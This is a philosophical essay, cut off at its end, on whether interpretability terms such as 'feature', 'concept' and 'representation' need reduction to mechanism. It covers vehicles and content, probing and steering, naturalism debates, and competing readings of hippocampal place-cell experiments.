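# Whether "concept", "feature" and "meaning" must be reduced to mechanism in interpretability

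## Concept, feature, meaning, and two kinds of naturalism

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs by finding the internal processes responsible. A neural network turns an image or a passage of text into numbers, combines them through many steps of arithmetic with other numbers set by training (the weights), and produces a label for the image or a guess at the next word. Most researchers go beyond the arithmetic in their explanations and write that a network has learned a concept, that part of it detects a feature, or that an internal pattern encodes a meaning. Researchers and philosophers disagree over whether such words explain anything as they stand, or only after someone has redefined them in terms of the arithmetic.

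Philosophers of mind spent much of the 1980s debating corresponding questions about brains. They asked how a physical state inside a head can be about something outside it, and whether scientists may speak of such "aboutness" before anyone has explained it. They called the project of explaining it "naturalising" representation, and philosophers who now write on interpretability have adopted much of their vocabulary.

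### One sentence, three claims

When interpretability researchers write "this direction represents the Golden Gate Bridge", they mean that the model has a pattern of internal activity, a direction, that they can locate and measure. They also mean that this pattern stands for one bridge in San Francisco, as opposed to suspension bridges in general, red things, or the words "Golden Gate". Usually they are also claiming that the pattern affects what the model writes, in ways that make sense if it stands for the bridge.

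Philosophers call the internal pattern a vehicle and what it represents its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a vehicle as an internal symbol, signal or aspect of activity whose function is to encode content. It defines content as the external condition (an object, property, relation or whole proposition) that makes sense of the causal interactions between vehicles, and uses the bridge as one of its examples. On a map, the lines are vehicles and the territory is content.

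Each of the claims can fail while the others hold. A direction might respond equally to the bridge, fog, cable cars and Alcatraz, in which case the vehicle exists but the label is wrong. Or the label might fit well while the direction has no effect on later layers, so the sentence doesn't explain anything about what the model writes.

### Reading and changing activations

Each layer of a model turns one list of numbers into another and passes it on. These lists are the activations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) writes the input as *a*₀ and each later list as *a*ₗ = *f*ₗ(*a*ₗ₋₁), where *f*ₗ is whatever layer *l* computes; the last list is the output. A list of *n* numbers is a point in *n*-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space along which researchers suspect some property varies.

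Suppose a layer has only three neurons (real ones have thousands) and their activations on some input are (2, 0, 1). To find how far the input lies along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), which has length one, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results: 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2. The direction runs across two neurons, and neither has to track the property in question on its own.

Researchers test whether activations carry information about a property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused or complied, then checks whether the activations at some layer predict the label. If they do, Joshi and colleagues conclude only that refusal is decodable from that layer. They argue that this does not show that the model represents refusal there, because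 an earlier layer might encode something else that influences both the activations and the refusal.

The other basic tool is intervention, which means changing an internal state and observing the downstream effects. In the three-neuron example, ablation removes the activation's component along the direction. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) leaves (0.8, 0, −0.6), which has no component along the direction. Steering can instead increase that component, and adding five units along the direction to the original activation gives (5, 0, 5). In patching, the researcher copies in activations that the model produced on a different input. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researcher compares the outputs. If refusals become rarer after an ablation, the intervention affects refusal under the test conditions. Joshi and colleagues warn against calling the ablated part *the* refusal mechanism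 on that evidence, or expecting the effect to carry over to new kinds of prompt. They also cite work in which a probe read a property accurately, but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour.

So probes provide evidence about the vehicle, and interventions about its causal role. Content is harder to establish with either method. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no probe on that data can show which of them a direction tracks. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Researchers will be able to distinguish some rival contents once they think of the right test. Whether they could distinguish all of them is a question for a theory of content, which explains what makes a vehicle represent one thing and not another.

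### What "feature" names

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both vehicles and contents, sometimes on the same page. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues (2020), writing about image classifiers, mostly put features inside the network. They write that "Features are connected by weights" and that early layers contain "features like edge or curve detectors". But they also describe neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", and those features, such as heads, belong to dogs. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for contents. They write that, ideally, a neuron responds only to one "specific visual feature", and their examples (redness, a dog's snout) are properties of the picture. Elsewhere they describe features as "directions" or "neurons in sufficiently large models".

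Later papers use "feature" in other senses. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is "simply a subspace" of the space of activations, possibly after a change of coordinates. It can be one direction or several taken together, whether or not anyone can interpret it. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and researchers who train them call those entries features. Williams and colleagues, at a first pass, describe features as involving a correspondence between something in the model and an external condition that the model exploits. On this description, a feature is closer to the relation between vehicle and content than to either of them.

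The distinction between vehicle and content matters because the same evidence doesn't settle both kinds of question. Whether a vision model encodes dogs in single neurons or in directions is a question about vehicles, and whether it represents dogs or merely fluffy things is one about content. Someone can answer the first precisely and have no evidence on the second. A reader of the essay commented that the vehicle–content ambiguity may be the milder one, since either way a feature is part of some decomposition of a whole. The commenter found it harder to separate features that researchers identify by local statistics from features they identify by their effect on the entire computation. This is a fair point, but it concerns a different distinction, since both sorts of feature are vehicles. A vehicle that stands out statistically may still have little effect on the computation.

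### "Representation" and "concept"

The meaning of "representation" shifts in a similar way. In much machine-learning writing, the word covers any intermediate activation pattern, whatever it does. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes the engineering sense a little more narrowly, as an internal encoding of data that a model can use to perform some operation, and accepts that sense for engineering purposes. Philosophers also require a representation to have the function of carrying content about something outside the system and so of guiding behaviour, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. If a horse in bad light triggers the state that normally goes with dogs, a philosopher wants to be able to say that the state misrepresents the horse as a dog. Correlation alone does not permit this, because the state also correlates with the category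 "dog or horse in bad light". The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem.

Landau and Keren give a recent example of conflating the two senses of representation. Huh and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of many models and found that larger and better models increasingly agree on which inputs resemble which. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis proposes that the models are converging because they all approximate one underlying reality. They measured representation in the engineering sense, but a conclusion about what the models represent needs the philosophical sense, and similarity between two sets of activations does not determine what either set is about. The measurement may also be flawed. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) showed that chance correlations increase as activation spaces grow. When they corrected for this, many of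 the reported similarities disappeared, though some agreement on local structure remained.

"Concept" adds something to "feature", but writers differ on what. Williams and colleagues, following the philosopher David Chalmers, use it loosely for contents smaller than a complete thought: objects, properties and relations, such as *Paris* or *capital of*. A proposition such as *Paris is the capital of France* differs because it can be true or false, and a model that represents Paris and France might still have no state with that proposition as its content. Crediting a model with concepts in this sense suggests that it has reusable pieces from which such propositions could be made. In the theory of causal representation learning, as Joshi and colleagues describe it, concepts are instead variables that a human could understand and that generate the data. These concepts are in the world, or in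 the researcher's model of it, before any network is trained.

Psychologists use "concept" in a third way, for a mental structure that lets someone sort things into kinds, but they disagree about its form. Stich and Laurence (1994), in *Intentionality and Naturalism*, list the candidates: a definition, a weighted list of typical characteristics, a stock of remembered examples, or no internal structure. A direction along which activation rises with dogs is compatible with several of these, so saying that the network has the concept *dog* claims much more than the direction supports. "Meaning" is mostly another word for content, used chiefly for words and sentences.

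### What counts as a mechanism

The word "mechanism" suggests clockwork, and philosophers of science used to understand it that way, but a group now known as the New Mechanists has given it a broader sense. Williams and colleagues adopt a version in which a mechanism is "a set of entities and activities, organised to produce or maintain a phenomenon". According to Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem*, the New Mechanists no longer require mechanisms to be machines, to have parts with neat boundaries, or to serve a purpose.

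They also gave up the idea that a mechanistic explanation must go down to the smallest parts. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in an account of vision, and it can itself be explained by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither account is more properly mechanistic than the other. What a part does also depends on the larger system around it, through feedback and inhibition for example, so the explanation has to include that system as well as the parts. Williams and colleagues apply this to networks and conclude that no level of description is uniquely the mechanism, and that interpretability researchers can therefore dismiss the charge of "reductionism". If this is right, asking for a mechanism behind "this direction represents the bridge" is different from asking for a list of multiplications.

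It is unclear how much this definition of a mechanism covers. In a synapse, ion channels cannot swap places with neurotransmitters without stopping transmission. The molecules of a flowing liquid can swap places freely, and it is unclear whether the liquid also counts as a mechanism. Michael Silberstein has objected that a definition loose enough to admit everything would be trivial. Philosophers have also long disagreed about how much detail an explanation needs. David Kaplan and Carl Craver hold that a model explains more as it identifies more of the relevant parts and causes. Mazviita Chirimuuta replies that some models in neuroscience explain by leaving the parts out. These models show that a computation is an efficient way to solve a problem, and many different mechanisms could carry out that computation. Philosophers call this possibility multiple realisation, and it is one of the standard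 reasons for thinking that higher-level terms are worth keeping.

The definition allows us to describe a part of a mechanism as a curve detector, which already mentions a content. Someone who wants "feature" or "concept" reduced to mechanism presumably wants the parts described without such words, and that further requirement needs a separate argument.

### Three things "reduce" can mean

A person who asks for a reduction of "represents" may be asking for a definition. Fodor once stated the minimum requirement as "R represents S" is true if and only if C, where C contains no word for meaning or aboutness. If this is meant as a definition, C has to spell out what "represents" means and hold in every imaginable case. Stich and Laurence think almost no word can meet this standard. Centuries of effort have produced no accepted definition of "knowledge" or "cause", and "paint" and "pig" also lack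 one, as Fodor himself stressed. We don't conclude from this that there are no pigs, and a failure to define "represents" in terms of weights and activations wouldn't show that networks represent nothing.

Another request is for the facts that make each instance true. Chemists had to discover that water is H₂O; they couldn't have learned it by reflecting on the word. Similarly, one can ask which facts about a direction, its causes, its history in training and its use by later layers make it represent the bridge. These facts need not all lie inside the network. An atom-for-atom copy of a hundred-dollar bill is counterfeit because the Treasury didn't print it, yet genuine bills exist and can be used to buy things. Stich and Laurence use this example to show that a property can be real without depending only on the present internal state of the thing that has it. Two networks with identical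 weights might then differ in content because of how they came about or where they run. Shea (2013) also argues, in *Naturalising Representational Content*, that what gives a state its content may differ between kinds of system, with no general formula covering them all.

The most drastic request is to replace the term, by explaining without it and checking whether the explanation loses anything. William Ramsey tried this on cognitive science. According to Coelho Mollo's *Content Pragmatism Defended* (2017), he concluded that most talk of representation there could be replaced by talk of causal relays without explanatory loss. Other philosophers have disputed this result for at least some areas of research. Still, the method is sound enough, and it only requires comparing two explanations, which can be done without a theory of content.

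Stich and Laurence surveyed the senses of "naturalise" they could find, including the claim that physical facts fix all the facts about content (that content "supervenes" on the physical). They argued that in none of these senses would a failure to naturalise content be both likely and a reason to think that nothing represents anything. They admitted that they might have missed a sense. Their argument is a good defence of the predicate "represents" in general, but it doesn't support any particular label on a particular direction, which may be false for ordinary reasons.

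### Ontological and methodological naturalism

How much reduction to demand depends on what one thinks makes something natural. In *When Naturalisms Collide*, Hochstein illustrates ontological naturalism with a view that Lawrence Shapiro (1997) named "Lego naturalism". The Lego naturalist holds that to naturalise representation one must "show how to build it from the right kinds of pieces", and the right pieces are those that sciences without any notion of content already describe: causes, correlations and evolutionary histories. If nobody can build representation this way, the Lego naturalist concludes that it isn't real. Hochstein also quotes Samuel Taylor, who distinguishes ontological naturalisation, which accounts for content in terms of physical or spatiotemporal entities, from methodological naturalisation, which accounts for it in terms of "entities that play a role in (cognitive)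 scientific explanations".

Methodological naturalists don't require a theory's ingredients to pass a test before they accept the theory. Newton's gravity acted across empty space, which troubled him and led his European critics to call it occult, but the theory worked and physicists kept the force. Shapiro takes this side, and says that whether aboutness is natural depends on whether cognitive science is a successful science. Taylor likewise holds, in *Cognitive Instrumentalism about Mental Representations* (2021), that scientists can accept theories that posit representations without waiting for philosophers to naturalise content.

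The ontological naturalist replies that a theory's success is a poor guide to what exists. Physicists make good predictions using ideal gases, and biologists using infinite populations, though neither group believes such things exist. A theory that mentions representations could be indispensable in the same way and still be false.

Hochstein marks the difference with a pair of terms from the philosopher of mathematics Penelope Maddy. A robust realist about sets thinks they exist independently of the practice of set theory, and so must explain why set theorists' methods should be reliable guides to them. A thin realist thinks sets are simply the things set theorists learn about by those methods, so no further explanation is needed. Similarly, a robust realist about content in networks wants to know why successful steering should be evidence that a direction is really about the bridge. A thin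 realist thinks that once the methods of a successful science support that attribution, there is no further question of whether the direction is really about the bridge. Hochstein doubts that anyone can practise either naturalism without borrowing from the other.

Ontological naturalism need not require a translation for every representational term. Fodor wrote that "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else", though he was among the firmest opponents of the idea that words have definitions. He asked that representational properties be identical with non-representational ones, or perhaps only supervene on them. Shea says explicitly that reduction is one option among others. Many sciences deal in properties that nobody can reduce to basic physics, and he counts them as natural because the physical facts fix them and because they have informative explanatory links to the properties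 that other sciences describe. These links may be rough generalisations with exceptions. A Lego naturalist who accepts this must still be able to say what the bricks are and how they hold together, but can keep the word "represents".

### Why the dispute is about content

Locating the vehicles in a brain is a research problem. In an artificial network, anyone with access can record every activation and change any of them, and nobody doubts that a direction is a computational item with causes and effects. The doubt is over which directions to care about, since a layer contains endlessly many and researchers single out a few because they respond to something people have a word for. Mace and Roskies, writing about brains in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that assigning content is central to how scientists identify the causal structures they take to be real, and they suspect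 that vehicles may be as indeterminate as contents.

Shea observes that defenders of representation usually grant that vehicles interact through their non-semantic properties, so a complete causal description of the system, from input to output, can leave out what anything represents. For a network, that description already exists as code and weights. On Shea's account, describing what the parts represent adds the connection between the internal process and the surroundings in which the system succeeds or fails at a task. He thinks this connection rests on facts about correlations, effects at the output and what the system evolved or learned to do, so content built from those facts is as real as they are.

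The philosopher Frances Egan draws a different lesson from much the same starting point. One of her examples is the early visual system, which on a well-known theory finds edges by applying a mathematical function to light intensities. If the same mechanism received signals from sound waves instead, it would compute the same function. She concludes that edges are not part of the computational theory. Scientists add them as an interpretation, to show how computing that function amounts to seeing. Both readings fit all the causal facts, so more recording and steering may not by themselves settle which is right.

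Philosophers hold four main positions, and each implies a verdict on the sentence about the bridge. The descriptions of the first, third and fourth positions, and most of the description of the second, follow Coelho Mollo, who calls the first three robust realism, primitivism and content pragmatism.

- Reductive: the direction represents the bridge because it stands in some natural relation to it, which a philosopher can in principle describe without representational words (Fodor, Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan).
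- Non-reductive: the direction represents the bridge, and a successful science may use that fact without reducing it to anything else (Tyler Burge).
- Deflationary: the direction is real, and "the bridge" is a gloss that researchers add for their own explanatory purposes (Egan).
- Eliminative: the direction is real, and a good explanation of the model would leave the bridge out (for brains, Paul Churchland on beliefs and desires, and more radically Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin on representational content as a whole).

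The two naturalisms do not map one-to-one onto the four positions. A methodological naturalist can be non-reductive but might also be deflationary, and it is hard to say how much these positions differ in practice, since both keep the talk of content and neither tries to build it out of mechanism. Maddy faced a similar choice between thin realism and arealism, the view that mathematicians develop fruitful concepts without claiming that sets exist. As Leng explains in *Critical Review of Penelope Maddy, Defending the Axioms*, Maddy concluded that no fact settles which view is correct, and Leng agrees with her about mathematics. The same may not hold for content, because attributions of content to a network can be wrong in ways that show up in behaviour. If a researcher labels the direction as being about the bridge when it is about fog, testing it on a foggy picture of Lisbon should reveal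 the mistake.

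## Place cells, and three readings of one set of experiments

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some neurons in the rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain's temporal lobe, fired when the animal was in a particular part of a platform. Neuroscientists now call these neurons place cells and commonly say that they represent where the rat is. Philosophers who accept the recordings still disagree about that description. Some think the experiments discovered what the cells represent, others think "location" is a label that scientists add for their own purposes, and a few think the cells represent nothing.

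### What O'Keefe and colleagues recorded

*Investigating neural representations* (Bechtel, 2014) follows the research from its beginnings. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky knew that rats with a damaged hippocampus navigate badly, and they implanted electrodes there to record individual neurons. Of the 76 neurons, 8 fired only or mostly when the rat was in a particular spot and facing a particular way. They attributed the activity of another 14 to arousal or attention and of 21 to movement. The evidence was weak, since the eight cells responded only while an experimenter held the rat with a hand over its back. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky nevertheless proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a map of the surroundings.

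O'Keefe got better evidence in 1976 by letting rats run on a raised maze with three arms. This time 26 of 50 neurons responded mainly to location. Twenty fired when the rat was in or ran past a certain region, which he named the cell's place field. The other six fired most when the rat failed to find the usual food or water there and began sniffing around.

He also checked whether the cells were responding to something simpler than location. They kept firing in the dark, so they didn't need current visual input. Replacing an arm of the maze with another of the same size didn't stop them either, so their firing didn't depend on the smell or feel of that arm. In 1978 he and Conway hung a curtain around an enclosure and mounted four cues on the wall inside. Turning the whole arrangement relative to the room made no difference. When they removed all four cues, the cells fired everywhere. Two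 cues were often enough for normal firing, and no single cue seemed to control it.

In a later experiment, O'Keefe and Speakman removed the cues and made the rat wait before it ran for food. The cells still fired in the appropriate places, even when the rat had to take a detour. A conditioned response to a particular sight or smell would presumably have stopped when the cue disappeared.

Calling these cells a "map" is slightly misleading, because neighbouring cells don't correspond to neighbouring places as neighbouring points on a paper map do. Researchers think that connections between the cells encode how the places are related. Which location a place cell represents, if it represents one, also depends on the environment the rat is in. O'Keefe and Conway found that 15 of 34 cells had place fields both on a platform and in a T-shaped maze, with no obvious relation between the two arrangements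 of fields.

### What remapping experiments vary

Remapping is a change in place cells' responses caused by a change in cues. To study it, researchers alter one feature of an enclosure and see which cells are affected. Muller and Kubie (1987) put rats in a grey cylinder, 76 centimetres across, with a white card covering 100 degrees of the wall. When they moved the card 90 degrees around the wall, the place fields also rotated 90 degrees in all but one case. When they removed the card, the fields rotated unpredictably. A barrier inside the cylinder changed only the cells whose fields it stood in, and a transparent barrier had the same effect, so the cause wasn't a blocked view.

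Other manipulations gave less clear-cut results. Changing the card from white to black gradually altered about half the cells over three 32-minute sessions. Moving a rat from a white cylinder to a grey one of the same shape caused widespread remapping. In some studies, changing the task or teaching the rat to fear something did too.

Leutgeb and colleagues (2005) made some sense of this by separating where a cell fires from how fast it fires. Changing the colour or shape of an enclosure within one room often changed firing rates tenfold but left the place fields where they were. Putting identical enclosures in different rooms changed both the rates and the fields. The researchers proposed that the identity of the firing cell carries information about place, while its rate carries information about other things, such as wall colour.

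If firing rate carries information about the walls, it is a poor guide to the rat's exact position within a place field. O'Keefe and Recce (1993) found that the timing of spikes (the brief electrical pulses that neurons fire) is a better guide. Electrical activity in the hippocampus rises and falls about 6 to 12 times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. As the rat crosses a place field, the cell's bursts of spikes come slightly earlier in each successive cycle, so a cell might produce nine bursts in eight cycles. Jensen and Lisman (2000) reconstructed a rat's position on a track from the firing of 38 neurons, and including spike timing made the reconstruction 43 percent more accurate.

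### The experiments as a search for content

Bechtel finds it hard to understand why anyone would do this work except to learn what the cells represent. He says neuroscientists hypothesize early on about what the cells represent, and use the hypothesis to decide what to look for next. If some cells represent location, then other cells must supply the information they need, and something further along must use the result. Researchers who looked for these found more kinds of cell in neighbouring regions, such as grid cells, which fire at many regularly spaced places, and head-direction cells, which fire when the rat faces a certain way. The researchers also changed their minds about the vehicle, meaning the aspect of the cells' activity that carries the content. They had mostly taken it to be firing rate until they learned about spike timing.

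Bechtel is a mechanist, and he sees no conflict between mechanism and representation. Many biological mechanisms transform a substance, as fermentation turns sugar into alcohol, but the brain largely controls other parts of the body. To do this, it needs information about those parts and about the surroundings. For Bechtel, saying what a part of the brain represents is therefore part of saying what it does in the mechanism.

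This is also Bechtel's answer to Ramsey, who would count a neuron that merely responds to a stimulus as a causal relay. Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, illustrate Ramsey's worry with skin, which darkens in the sun although we wouldn't say that it represents the sun. Bechtel can reply that place cells differ from a tan because the rat uses them to control where it goes.

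The evidence that rats use place cells is weaker than the evidence about what makes the cells fire. O'Keefe and Nadel cut the main pathway into and out of the hippocampus. The rats then couldn't learn to find water that was always in the same place, though they did somewhat better when a light always marked it. Jeffery and colleagues (2003) changed the conditions of a navigation task, which made all the place cells remap, and the rats' success fell from 91 to 70 percent. Since this was still above chance, Jeffery and colleagues concluded that the rats weren't navigating by the cells. Colgin and colleagues (2008) pointed to the size of the drop and suggested that the remaining success came from other neural processes. Neither conclusion is secure. The drop would be expected if place cells were one of several aids to navigation, but if the change in conditions disturbed other cells too, the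 drop might have had nothing to do with place cells.

Bechtel's argument from the researchers' aims is also limited, because it shows only that neuroscientists believe place cells have contents and that this belief has been fruitful. They could still be wrong about what they have found, since fruitful hypotheses are sometimes false.

### Content as a gloss

*Precis of Deflating Mental Representation* summarises Egan's 2025 book, in which she defends three claims. The first is that calling a state a representation doesn't presuppose any special relation between the state and what it is about. The second is that content is not essential to a state, so the same kind of state could have had different content or none. The third is that people attribute content to states for practical purposes.

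Egan's simplest example of how computational theories explain is a device that adds. Mace and Roskies describe two mappings in her account. A realisation function *R* groups the device's physical states into the structures that matter for the computation, called vehicles. An interpretation function *I* then assigns a number to each vehicle. The device adds if, whenever input states *p* and *q* cause output state *r*, *I*(*R*(*r*)) = *I*(*R*(*p*)) + *I*(*R*(*q*)). We could say that the states represent these numbers, which Egan calls mathematical contents, but she sees little point in asking whether they *really* do. The mapping is a compact description of how the device's states cause one another, and scientists are justified in using it if it gets the causes right.

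A complete theory of this kind also specifies the algorithm, the structures it works on and how neurons realise them. Egan adds what she calls the ecological component, which consists of facts about the animal's normal environment, including reliable correlations between things outside the animal and structures inside it. These facts explain why computing a certain function is enough for the animal to succeed. In early vision, for example, the computation finds edges because light intensity in our surroundings usually changes sharply at edges. For Egan, the theory proper consists of these parts and already explains the animal's success.

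Anything scientists add about what a structure represents is part of what Egan calls the intentional gloss. Scientists need a gloss because they start from abilities described in terms of content, such as knowing where an object is, and must show that the causal account is relevant to those abilities. With a gloss, they can also call some runs of the process accurate and others mistaken. Mace and Roskies mention that Egan also allows scientists to use the gloss to pick out the part of a long causal chain that matters to them, and as a placeholder for something nobody has discovered yet.

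The best gloss depends on the purpose. When a frog snaps at a fly, the same internal state correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. Egan says in reply to a reader that a theorist may choose any of these as the state's content, depending on whether the question is about the frog's place in its environment, its survival or how its prey-catching mechanism works.

Hochstein applies Egan's view to place cells. Scientists could model the same firing as a vector moving through an abstract space. They could then change the vector by changing the firing, but nobody would conclude that the cell contains a vector. On Egan's view, saying "this cell represents the north-east corner" similarly helps connect the cell's activity to the rat's ability to find its way, but doesn't describe anything further in the cell.

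Egan's view, like Bechtel's, can explain why it is reasonable to run the remapping experiments he describes. Her ecological component requires scientists to know which features of the surroundings go with which internal states, and she expects them to form and test hypotheses about this. Moving a white card around a cylinder is a good way to do that.

Mace and Roskies think Egan cannot be a realist about vehicles while leaving contents out of the theory. Neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with a variable they take to be the content, and then revise the vehicle and the content together, sometimes switching from firing rate to timing or from single cells to populations. The history of place cells supports Mace and Roskies. According to Bechtel, earlier researchers averaged the timing of spikes over many trials, which hid the pattern in it. O'Keefe and Recce found the pattern by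 examining a rat's individual runs through a place field. Mace and Roskies predict that Egan's view will collapse into either pragmatism about both vehicles and contents or full realism about representation.

However, they concede that a finished theory might describe the neural tissue in purely causal terms, and Egan's claim is about the finished theory. O'Keefe and Recce needed the idea that a cell's spikes might vary with the rat's position. That is a hypothesis about a correlation, which Egan can include in the theory proper. But a realist such as Shea, who thinks content consists largely of correlations that a system exploits, can then object that Egan's ecological component already contains the content and that she has only declined to call it that.

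Chirimuuta makes a different criticism in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*. She shares Egan's doubts about naturalising content, but objects to a passage in the book where Egan sees some truth in eliminativism. Egan's reason is that representation and content "will eventually drop out" of a naturalistic explanation. Chirimuuta replies that they drop out because scientific explanations admit only causal relations to begin with, not because scientists discovered that there are no others. She borrows a distinction from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars between the space of causes and the space of reasons, in which we justify and criticise what people think. If aboutness belongs in the space of reasons, its absence from a causal theory is no evidence that it doesn't exist.

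This seems right about people's thoughts, but it doesn't help much with place cells. We can't ask a neuron for a justification, as we can ask a person to justify a belief about where the exit is. Chirimuuta herself accepts that one may be deflationary about the representational terms scientists use to interpret their computational models.

### Firing as part of the action

In *Similarity-Based Cognition*, Segundo-Ortin and Hutto challenge the most popular argument that place cells have content whether or not anyone describes them. Cells whose fields are close together tend to be active together, so the pattern of joint activity mirrors the distances between places. The closer this similarity, the better the rat does. Many philosophers infer that the pattern represents the layout of the surroundings, with varying accuracy.

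Segundo-Ortin and Hutto accept that the similarity exists and helps the rat, but deny that it therefore has content. The level of the tide varies with the position of the moon, and we can use it to make true or false statements about the moon, but that doesn't make the tide itself right or wrong about anything. They also deny that a system has content just because it corrects its own mismatches. They imagine a machine that tries one key after another in a lock and moves on when it meets resistance, without representing the fit as bad.

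Some philosophers fall back on a weaker claim, that the brain uses place cells as a map whether or not they have content. Their best evidence is that place cells sometimes fire for places where the rat is not. Johnson and Redish (2007) trained rats in mazes where a wrong turn meant a run of about three metres. The rats often paused at the last junction, and the cells for the places ahead fired in sequence, first along one branch and then along the other. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013) had rats return to a remembered "home" in an open arena two metres square. Before a rat set off, its place cells fired in a sequence that predicted its path.

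Segundo-Ortin and Hutto argue that this is planning only if some other part of the brain evaluates the sequences and uses them to choose a route. Johnson and Redish had said much the same, and researchers writing in 2013 still didn't know how the sequences affected behaviour. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto prefer Shaun Gallagher's suggestion that the early firing is "a constitutive part of the action itself", which would make the activity before a run the start of the run.

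They are right to ask for evidence of evaluation. Their alternative fits Pfeiffer and Foster's result well, because the firing matched the path the rat then took. Johnson and Redish's result is harder to explain this way. The rat goes down only one branch, so the firing for the other branch can't be the beginning of that run. One could count the pause and hesitation as part of the action, but an action that includes running through the options before taking one is hard to distinguish from planning.

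### Using "represents" without reducing it

All three readings presuppose that we must either say what it is for the cells to represent something or explain the representation away. Methodological naturalists reject that demand. Poldrack (2020) writes in *The physics of representation* that neuroscientists use "representation" broadly and without controversy, though philosophers argue about it. Shapiro holds that the success of the theories that use the term settles whether representations are natural. Daniel Weiskopf adds that a cognitive model can meet every relevant standard of explanation without essential reference to the neurons that implement it. Researchers can cite a rat's map to explain how it finds a shortcut, and test that explanation with mazes, before anyone knows which cells are involved.

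Burge's non-reductive position fits this well. For most attributions of content to place cells, it is clear what would show them to be wrong. Suppose we say that a cell represents the north-east corner. If its firing follows the white card when the card moves, we were wrong about what the cell represents. A scientist can discover this without a theory of content.

Ramstead and colleagues list four conditions that philosophers usually place on an account of representation. It should fit scientific practice, allow for misrepresentation, assign definite contents, and explain content without using semantic terms. The non-reductive view easily meets the first condition and drops the last. How well it meets the other two depends on the science, where the popularity of the word "representation" may hide some confusion. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks,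 2025), Luis Favela wonders whether even neuroscientists know what they mean by it, since different fields use it so differently. If they use it in several senses, they may need only some of them.

The ontological naturalist objects by comparing content to ideal gases. Alex Rosenberg, whom Hochstein quotes, similarly holds that creatures like us cannot do without attributing content, even though the attributions are false. But physicists didn't need a philosophical test to learn that ideal gases are fictions. They know that real molecules take up space and attract one another, and they can say roughly when ignoring this will lead to errors. The fact that some useful posits are fictions doesn't show that content is one. To show that it is, one would need a comparable account of what content idealises and where the idealisation breaks down. Egan comes closest to providing one, with a causal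 theory that is supposed to do the explaining without the gloss.

### Hochstein's argument

Hochstein argues that neither of the two naturalisms can work without the other, whereas we have so far treated them as rival tests that we could apply separately.

Hochstein begins with ontological naturalists. They must distinguish real cases of representation from those in which "represents" is a convenient figure of speech, but scientists use such language very widely. Carrie Figdor argues that scientists mean it literally when they apply it to single neurons, viruses, genes and plants. Many philosophers call this careless anthropomorphism. Hochstein asks how they know that we aren't making the same mistake about ourselves. The choice of cases matters because it shapes the theory. John Searle allows real representation only in living things, so his theory must explain what living things have that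 computers lack. Someone who counts computers as real cases will look for a different explanation.

Ontological naturalists could avoid relying on science here by starting, as Angela Mendelovici does, from their own thoughts, which obviously seem to be about things. Hochstein doubts that introspection is free of theory. If we ask someone looking at a tree whether they notice the "aboutness" of their experience, they may well say that they notice a tree. We can persuade them by explaining that they might be dreaming, that the experience is in their head, and that it must therefore be an experience *of* a tree. By then we have taught them a theory, and they are using it to describe what they find. Hochstein also cites studies suggesting that the emotion concepts people have affect which emotions they experience. So ontological naturalists have no theory-free source of examples, and must use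 successful science to decide which ones to trust.

Methodological naturalists have the opposite difficulty. A common measure of a theory's success is whether scientists can intervene on something and change behaviour, but this leaves open what they intervened on. Hochstein's main example is the cognitive map. Edward Tolman introduced the term in 1948, after finding that rats would take more direct routes to a goal than the ones they had learned. O'Keefe and Nadel later argued that the hippocampus contains Tolman's map. Tyler Delmore argues that Tolman, who worked in the behaviourist tradition, used the map only as a metaphor for variables inside the animal that stimulus and response leave out. If Delmore is right, Tolman's success supports the map as a theorist's abstract device, while O'Keefe's supports a map that the brain encodes. Hochstein attributes the difference to what each was prepared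 to believe in before he began.

Hochstein finds the same pattern in the three readings of place cells. He says that all three fit the recordings and interventions, and that each comes with its own view of which further experiments are worth doing. A methodological naturalist might answer that every theory needs interpreting, but that this can wait until the theory is in place. Hochstein replies that scientists need some idea of a phenomenon before they can study it. Nedah Nemati points out that researchers who study sleep in animals have to start from their own experience of sleep. Helen Longino similarly points out that different fields define aggression differently and so test it with different interventions.

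Hochstein argues that neither project can therefore check the other. If we take Tolman's theory as our guide to what exists, we will reject O'Keefe's encoded maps, and if we take O'Keefe's, we will accept them. Either way, our conclusion was already assumed in the theory we chose. Hochstein concludes that the criteria for counting representations as natural are much less clear than both sides assume, and he faults both for this. He doesn't conclude that naturalism fails or that representations are unreal. Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini claim that scientists already observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, which assumes that the things they manipulate are representations. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto assume a demanding view of content and then report that the experiments don't support it.

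### Inseparable, or only entangled?

Hochstein shows that the two projects influence each other, but his examples don't establish his stronger claims that the projects can't be separated and can't constrain each other.

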